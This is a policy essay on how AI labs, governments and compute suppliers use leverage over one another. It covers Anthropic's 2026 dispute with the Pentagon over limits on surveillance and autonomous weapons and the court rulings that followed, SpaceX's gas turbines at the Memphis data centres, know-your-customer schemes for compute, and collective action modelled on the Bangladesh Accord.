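Unlike a private customer, an elected government can argue that voters made it responsible for defence, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use is overriding the voters. The UN Guiding Principles don't exempt sales to states on this ground.

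All of this mattered in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense could use its Claude models. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.)

### How the Pentagon got Claude

Anthropic reached the military mainly through other companies. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir to offer Claude on classified networks. Palantir is an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms.

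The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. Anthropic's usage policy therefore depends only on the Pentagon's promise to follow it, and Anthropic has no direct way to find out whether the Pentagon does.

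The policy allowed much that ordinary customers may not do, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave an example of such warfare, in which the model itself identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the strike.

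The second ban did not protect everyone, so it would not clearly have covered bulk surveillance like Unit 8200's, although the Guiding Principles protect people of every nationality.

For about two years the limits caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

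### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause, so exempting Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

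According to the district court, Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do. This objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. It also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. For example, an agency can buy the location records of millions of people from data brokers, but without AI it would never have enough analysts to turn them into a profile of each person. Unlike the objection about weapons, this problem gets worse as models improve.

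Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who would decide on such uses in future. A ban on something the customer doesn't plan to do barely restricts the customer now, but gives the supplier grounds to object if the plans change.

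One exchange made the Pentagon's worry more concrete. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company for a real-time exception to a limit. If they did propose this, it was a bad idea, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer. The two sides could instead have written exceptions into the contract, such as one for defence against incoming missiles.

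### A question about the Maduro raid

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation. Other press reports, citing US officials, said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's use and that the question had alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

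The court documents seem to describe the same episode, but they do not name the operation or the partner. Michael told the district court that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude. The court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the government took any action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

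The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard a related case, gave the incident more weight. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, and said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

A supplier that learns about its customer only through a middleman must ask questions to do due diligence. If it can lose the customer by asking, it will probably stop. A contract could prevent this by naming a cleared official on each side, setting regular times for them to talk, and stating that a question does not count as an objection.

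### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

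Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in an early ruling that, under this ban, a company could have lost its defence work because its customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

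Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March in two letters. Each relied on a different statute, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
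| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, insert unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, insert unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

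### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, not openly insisting on a contract term.

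The court also found serious faults in the Pentagon's procedure. The statute requires a discussion of milder measures, but the file contained none. The Pentagon's rules call for its intelligence under secretary to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. In his four-page memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

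The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. The Pentagon reviewed the designation and kept it in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

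In September, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude from its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to influence its model. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. The court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and had given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

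The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it decides in training what the next version will refuse. However, the evidence that this endangered the military is weak. The only refusal described in the California ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusal shows that the agency had the wrong version for its work, but it isn't good evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

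The appeals ruling could affect other labs, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. Under § 4713, the risk need not come from an adversary. Anthropic warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition was central to Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent.

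On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The September ruling does not overturn the California judgment, which rejects Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

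### What rival labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day of the ban. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the text it published allows the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction mostly repeats existing rules, and the Pentagon can change its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

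Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording that forbids the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use the service without a further agreement. These additions addressed part of Anthropic's concern, but the word "intentional" could still allow an agency to gather data about Americans while looking for something else.

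Other labs appear to have accepted broader terms. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Such statements of intent may help an official who wants to object to a use, but Google could do little with them if no official wanted to object.

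OpenAI relies more on technology and people than on contract terms. It said it would run its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, keep control of its safety filters, and involve its own engineers with security clearances. In a leaked memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo's tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

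The technical measures add safeguards that Anthropic lacked. A lab that runs the model itself can block requests, and cloud hosting makes it harder to build the model into a drone that loses contact with its base. Engineers on site may notice a project that no filter would catch.

A filter can't easily tell whether a list of phone numbers belongs to foreign soldiers or American protesters. An engineer may recognise the difference, but secrecy rules could prevent them from telling the public or even most colleagues. If the contract allows every lawful use, neither the filter nor the engineer has a clear rule to enforce. Anthropic's contract listed forbidden uses, but the company had no way to detect them. OpenAI seems to have weaker terms but a better chance of detecting such uses.

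OpenAI's approach is also hard to reconcile with the appeals court's reasoning. If a supplier's influence over its model is a security risk, a company that controls the filters and has staff on site poses more of that risk than one that hands over a finished model. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's approach anyway, which suggests that it cared more about the refusal of its contract term than about the technology.

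### Claude and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The US military confirmed that it was using AI and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Newsweek reported in November that Palantir's Maven system had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

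One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

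His answer is consistent with the court record, since Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or their risk scores. Anthropic therefore can't tell whether it is linked to the children's deaths. Before supplying a system that may help choose targets, a lab should get the customer to agree that, after a serious incident, someone with clearance will tell the lab what went wrong.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented such a strike if, as the military says, people made the final decisions. A person who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day may have only minutes to check each one, but the weapon is still not fully autonomous. A limit for this kind of use might set a minimum review time or require a fresh check of any building near a school.

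### Who should decide

The Pentagon has practical and democratic reasons to object when suppliers restrict how it uses their products. Soldiers need to know before a battle whether their tools will work. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions, nobody could plan an operation that used all their products. Companies also answer to shareholders, and voters can't remove a chief executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Justice Department said that Anthropic has "no right to contract" with the Pentagon, according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026).

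On the other side, a free country doesn't normally force a business to take part in everything the law permits. A printer may decline to print a party's leaflets without taking away anyone's right to vote for that party. Manufacturers also know where their products fail. If a ladder's maker says it holds 100 kilograms, a customer who needs it to hold 200 should buy a different one. Lawful uses also aren't always acceptable, because the executive branch often decides for itself what the law allows in secret programmes, and Congress may not have considered what AI makes possible.

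Both arguments can be right. The first is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, and the second is a good reason for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's, so the natural result is that they stop working together. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and both sides agreed in court that the Pentagon may choose whose AI it buys. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

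The argument from democratic authority does not support what the government did beyond that. Voters' right to control the army does not depend on whether a bakery that supplies the army also uses Claude to answer its email. The argument is also weaker for surveillance of Americans than for battlefield decisions, because a government that watches its own voters can interfere with the process that gives it authority. A statute would be the best way to settle both limits, because it would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed it. Until Congress passes one, a lab can decide what it will sell, provided it tells the customer before the customer depends on the product.

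### Threats against a replaceable supplier

Anthropic had little leverage under the inequality p × L > G. The Pentagon's loss, L, was mainly the cost and delay of switching, because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic the same day. The Pentagon's gain, G, was the freedom to use AI as it liked and the chance to warn other suppliers.

Switching was difficult for the government, since it allowed six months for the change and was at war for part of that time, so a sudden withdrawal might have hurt it. But Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the transition was complete, so p, the chance that it would cut the military off, was close to zero. The offer was responsible, because a sudden change of systems could have harmed soldiers and civilians, and a cutoff would have seemed to confirm that the company was a danger.

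The Pentagon had far more leverage over Anthropic. Its agreement with the company was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. Most of the threatened loss came from the government's power over other companies. According to the district court, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts or fears, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

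Anthropic still refused, partly because it thought giving up the limits would undermine its reason for existing. A threat also works best if the target believes that giving in will end the threat. In court, the government said it was concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. The judge concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

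The Pentagon could get everything the refusal denied it elsewhere. The refusal may still have influenced what the Pentagon got, because OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after the dispute drew attention to them. We can't separate this effect from the effect of public criticism of OpenAI.

The government became more cooperative when Anthropic had a model that rivals could not match. In April, after Anthropic announced its security model Mythos Preview, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using the model. There is no public evidence that any agency accepted the two limits in exchange for access. A lab has its best chance of getting such limits when it has a model like that and has not yet handed it over, and that chance lasts only until a rival offers something similar on easier terms.

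## Leverage between AI labs and compute suppliers

AI labs need computing power before they can sell a model, and most rent much of it from other companies. As a customer, a lab can press its supplier over harm the supplier causes while serving it, such as pollution from a data centre's power plant. The supplier can press the lab over what the lab builds, and its threat to stop service is usually stronger than the lab's threats as a customer.

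### What a lab can ask for

| Concern | What the lab can ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Permits before generators start, exhaust tests, and a date for switching to cleaner power | A delay costs the lab computing power |
| Labour | Accident and pay records for builders, guards and technicians, including subcontractors' staff | Much of the building work may be over before the lab signs |
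| Security | Checks on staff who can reach the servers, encryption keys the lab controls, prompt notice of break-ins | The supplier may not want to reveal its defences |
| Other tenants | Separate machines and networks | The supplier may have promised the others confidentiality |

A lab is directly linked to the exhaust from a power plant that runs its servers, but not to fraud that another tenant commits on separate machines in the same building. The lab may still want to know about other tenants for security reasons.

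Labs have commercial reasons to insist that suppliers maintain good security, because a thief who copies a model's weights takes the lab's most valuable asset. Pollution and workplace injuries harm other people, so a lab may be tempted to drop its environmental and safety demands in return for earlier delivery. The lab could guard against this by making someone outside the team that buys its computing power responsible for those demands.

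### Suppliers that are also investors

Computing power is essential to a frontier lab, so whether a supplier is crucial under the UN test depends on whether the lab has a reasonable alternative. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic said that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities" of computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $542 billion to future computing power and infrastructure.

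Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it spent years building software that distributes its work among different chips and clouds. It could probably replace a small supplier, but it would struggle to replace one of the largest within a few months because its rivals are competing for the same chips. The test therefore probably applies to the largest suppliers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, use its models, and sell them to others. If Anthropic threatened to move its work out of a polluting Amazon data centre, Amazon would lose some rent, but it could put Anthropic last in the queue for new chips or promote a rival's model to its cloud customers. Anthropic told investors that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that would help them compete. As shareholders, the suppliers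 would also lose money if Anthropic failed, which gives Anthropic some protection against a cutoff but not much help in a dispute over pollution.

Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its compute suppliers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will find land and power for data centres and manage them, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity for about $125 billion over five years. Anthropic can then set conditions on pollution and labour before construction starts.

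The plan also makes Anthropic more responsible for the results. A lab that orders a gas plant for its own use may contribute to the resulting pollution, while a tenant in someone else's building may only be linked to it. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that the company is relying on gas for its coming data centres and has said little about the effect on the climate. Climate Power, a campaign group, ranks Anthropic's air pollution footprint above that of SpaceX's AI business, based on its own tracker (*Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk*, 2026).

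### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in 2026. The local grid could not supply enough electricity as quickly as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

Colossus 1 opened in 2024. According to E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*, more than 30 turbines ran there for nearly a year without pollution controls or permits under the Clean Air Act. The county health department issued a permit in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups appealed against it, arguing that the department had failed to hold xAI accountable for installing 35 turbines before getting a permit.

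The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines by April 2026. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59 in July, and state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines the same month. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reported that the plant could by then generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

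| Site and number of turbines | Estimated emissions per year | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 35 turbines | 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides | Opponents' letter to local officials |
| Southaven, 27 turbines | About 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides | NAACP's legal complaint |
| Southaven, about half of 59 turbines | 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide, 22 tons of formaldehyde | Press reports from July 2026 |

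The Memphis Flyer reported the letter, and *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026) gives the July figures. Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. All these figures are estimates of what the turbines emit or could emit, not measurements of the air people breathe. They are also based on different numbers of turbines, so they do not show a trend. A tenant could start by asking SpaceX to measure the exhaust and publish the results.

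The noise is easier to observe. Gaffney visited a family near the Southaven plant whose children say the constant drone keeps them awake despite xAI's $7 million sound wall. Their mother does not think they could afford to move.

### The lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. It wants a court to order pollution controls and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that it had relied on what the state regulator told it.

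In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. On 19 October the court refused to dismiss the suit. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case.

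On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. The court has not yet decided on controls or penalties. Neighbours in Memphis filed a separate class action in September (Akers, *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*).

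### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison shows that the agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. SpaceX also rents computing power to Google and the start-up Reflection AI, though not necessarily in Memphis. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reported another deal, worth $1.11 billion a month, with a customer SpaceX did not name.

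Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* does not mention the turbines. It repeats a promise to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that Anthropic's US data centres cause. That promise does not address air quality, and Anthropic can keep it without asking anything of SpaceX. Anthropic may have raised the turbines privately, but the people of Southaven have no way to know.

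The turbines at Colossus 1 had a permit by May, so Anthropic did not rent the site while they were running without one. Colossus 2 is more of a problem because the NAACP had already sued when Anthropic signed, and Anthropic then enlarged its agreements several times up to October, while the plant had far more turbines than the complaint described. Anthropic is directly linked to the pollution from any turbines that power its servers. If it keeps expanding there and does nothing to reduce the harm, it could start contributing to that harm, like the hypothetical company in the OECD's example that kept buying data from a supplier that neglected its workers.

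### How much leverage Anthropic has over SpaceX

Anthropic appears to be a very powerful customer of SpaceX. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, up from the $1.25 billion a month agreed in the spring. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

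SpaceX, however, told the US financial regulator in June that if the agreements ended, it could "easily" rent the capacity to others because frontier computing power is so scarce. SpaceX was arguing that its business did not depend on the contracts and that it need not publish them, so it had a reason to make this claim. The claim is still plausible, given how many other tenants SpaceX has found. It is less plausible that SpaceX could make good use of Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had technical trouble connecting the site to its other data centres.

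The earlier inequality, p × L > G, helps show which demands could work. If SpaceX needed two months to find a new tenant, it would lose about $6.2 billion (L). Suppose Anthropic demanded that SpaceX turn off the Southaven plant. The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or about $18 billion to $21 billion a year for 1,775 megawatts. If SpaceX gains roughly that much from a year of running the turbines (G), it would refuse even if it were certain that Anthropic would leave. The shutdown might also cut power to Anthropic's own servers.

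A demand for pollution controls is much more promising. If controls cost $300 million (an invented figure), SpaceX would have reason to agree if it saw a 5% chance of losing Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic could also offer to pay part of the cost. The legal penalties put less pressure on SpaceX. Even if a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, or roughly 3% of the rent Anthropic expects to pay.

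Anthropic had its best opportunities to make demands each time it agreed to rent more chips, because it could have made the next block conditional on exhaust tests or controls. Under the current agreements, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could prepare a short list of demands for January, including a date for replacing the temporary turbines. It could also ask SpaceX to resume work on a delayed plant that would let Colossus 1 cool its chips with recycled water instead of Memphis's drinking water. 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center* argues that the water plant is the only meaningful improvement Anthropic could make there, since the site will not get cleaner energy soon. That may be too pessimistic, because better pollution controls don't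 require a new source of energy.

### When the supplier vets the lab

Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back the computing power it supplies to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the contract contains such a right. Musk also wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff before the deal to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed.

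SpaceX may not need to claim harm to humanity to cut Anthropic off, because it can end the agreements for any reason with 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX also sells a competing model, so even a justified cutoff would look like an attack on a rival. A fairer clause would define the harm, let an independent panel decide whether it had occurred, and give hospitals and other users time to move to another service.

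A cloud provider can also vet a model before selling it. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on its Azure cloud in May 2025. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on Musk's social network, X. The Verge reported that Microsoft then became cautious about the next version, Grok 4, and tested it while giving only a few customers access. Microsoft made Grok 4 more widely available on Azure at the end of September, with Microsoft's content filters on by default.

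This was a sensible use of a marketplace's power, but it could protect only people who used Grok through Azure, because xAI could reach the public without Microsoft through its own data centres, website and app. A cloud provider has far more leverage over a lab that trains its models on the provider's servers, because the lab could lose months of work if it had to move.

### Proposals to identify and report large customers

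In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that the United States government use this leverage by adapting the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers who bought more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold over time to cover frontier training without burdening ordinary customers. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a supplier can stop renting out a chip at any time but can't take back one it has sold.

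*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea by describing four roles for compute providers. They would secure models and hardware against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do, and help enforce the law, for example by denying service to a developer that breaks it. Verification is the hardest role because a provider has to learn enough about a customer's work without reading its data.

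The US government took up part of this plan. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on a 2021 presidential order, and the reports on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports but not for the identity checks.

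Export law restricted sales of advanced chips to China but generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a cloud provider may need a licence if it knows a Chinese customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

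Labs have reason to be wary of such schemes. Anthropic already worries about what its suppliers can learn from its use of their machines, and a reporting duty would require them to study that use more closely. A scheme could limit this risk by having the cloud provider report only the customer's identity and total use, and by barring the provider's own AI team from seeing the report.

### What a bill can reveal

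A cloud provider can detect a very large training run from its billing records. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

- Time on a single chip: 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds
- In chip-hours: 2.5 × 10¹¹ / 3,600 = about 69 million
- Time on 20,000 chips: 69 million / 20,000 = about 3,470 hours, or 145 days

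At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million. No cloud provider could overlook a customer that size, even without reading any of its files. Total chip-hours are a better signal than the length of the run, because 220,000 chips of the same speed, about as many as Colossus 1 has, would finish in 13 days.

A cloud provider can only roughly estimate how many operations a customer has run, because it knows how long it rented out the chips but not how efficiently the customer used them. If each chip could do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the customer achieved between 20% and 50% of that, the same rental could represent between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. The provider should therefore start asking questions when its estimate is still well below the legal threshold.

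A company that runs a popular chatbot could also rent 20,000 chips for 145 days without training anything. The cloud provider can often distinguish training from running a chatbot by the pattern of use. Training usually keeps a large group of chips busy day and night, with heavy data traffic among them, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of people using it.

Splitting a training run among clouds makes it harder to detect. If the developer divided the run equally among five clouds, each would see about 14 million chip-hours, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Splitting would also slow the run down, because its chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. Banks face a similar detection problem when customers break up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. A government could detect split runs by collecting reports from all the clouds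 at a lower threshold and adding them up, but it would also have to recognise when two customers have the same owner.

Renting chips to do harm with a finished model is even harder to detect. A fraud ring might run a downloaded model on eight chips for a week (1,344 chip-hours), about one fifty-thousandth of the training run. Its bill would look like those of thousands of small businesses. A threshold low enough to catch it would cover nearly every customer, so a cloud provider has to rely on complaints, identity checks and signs of stolen payment cards.

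These schemes also assume that the developer and the supplier are different companies. When SpaceX trains Grok at Colossus 2, no outside cloud provider bills it or sees its pattern of use. To cover such cases, a government would have to require reports from all chip operators, including those that don't rent out their chips.

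## Using leverage together with others

Officials can catch a training run split among five clouds only if all five report it. Similarly, refusing a customer stops it from getting service only if every lab that could serve it refuses. Suppose five labs could serve a debt collector that sends people false threats of arrest, and each has an 80% chance of turning it away. If the labs decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the collector has about a 67% chance of finding a lab that will serve it.

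Joint refusal raises L, the customer's loss, in the inequality p × L > G. It can also raise p. A lab that refuses alone may lose the revenue to a rival, so the customer has reason to think the lab is bluffing. The customer has less reason to think so if the rivals have committed to the same rule.

Acting together helps most when a customer depends on a few suppliers that agree on what is wrong. If the customer can run a downloaded model on its own machines, a refusal by five suppliers may achieve no more than a refusal by one. A single large supplier that doesn't take part can also undermine the effort. For example, the Israeli unit that lost some of Microsoft's services reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon's cloud.

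### The Bangladesh Accord

The best-known joint effort of this kind began after Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Until then, brands had mostly checked their suppliers separately. A factory that sold to several brands could ignore one brand's request for expensive repairs, and a brand that paid for repairs also protected its competitors' orders.

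Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. IBTimes UK's *Audit at Garment Factories in Bangladesh Finds Over 80,000 Safety Hazards* describes it as a legally binding agreement that covered more than 180 clothing companies. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it.

The Accord's engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire safety. The brands paid for the inspections through annual fees. This avoided the conflict of interest that weakens ordinary factory audits, in which factories choose and pay their own inspectors. *Bangladesh blowback* (Brown, 2014) describes the public reports that followed, which contained photographs of the hazards and a list of compulsory repairs with a deadline for each. A dozen factories had to evacuate temporarily because their buildings were so unsound.

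The brands also had to make sure the factories could afford the repairs. They could pay for the repairs directly, lend the factories money, invest jointly, or agree on prices that covered the cost. The contract did not fix how much each brand owed, so the amounts could be disputed.

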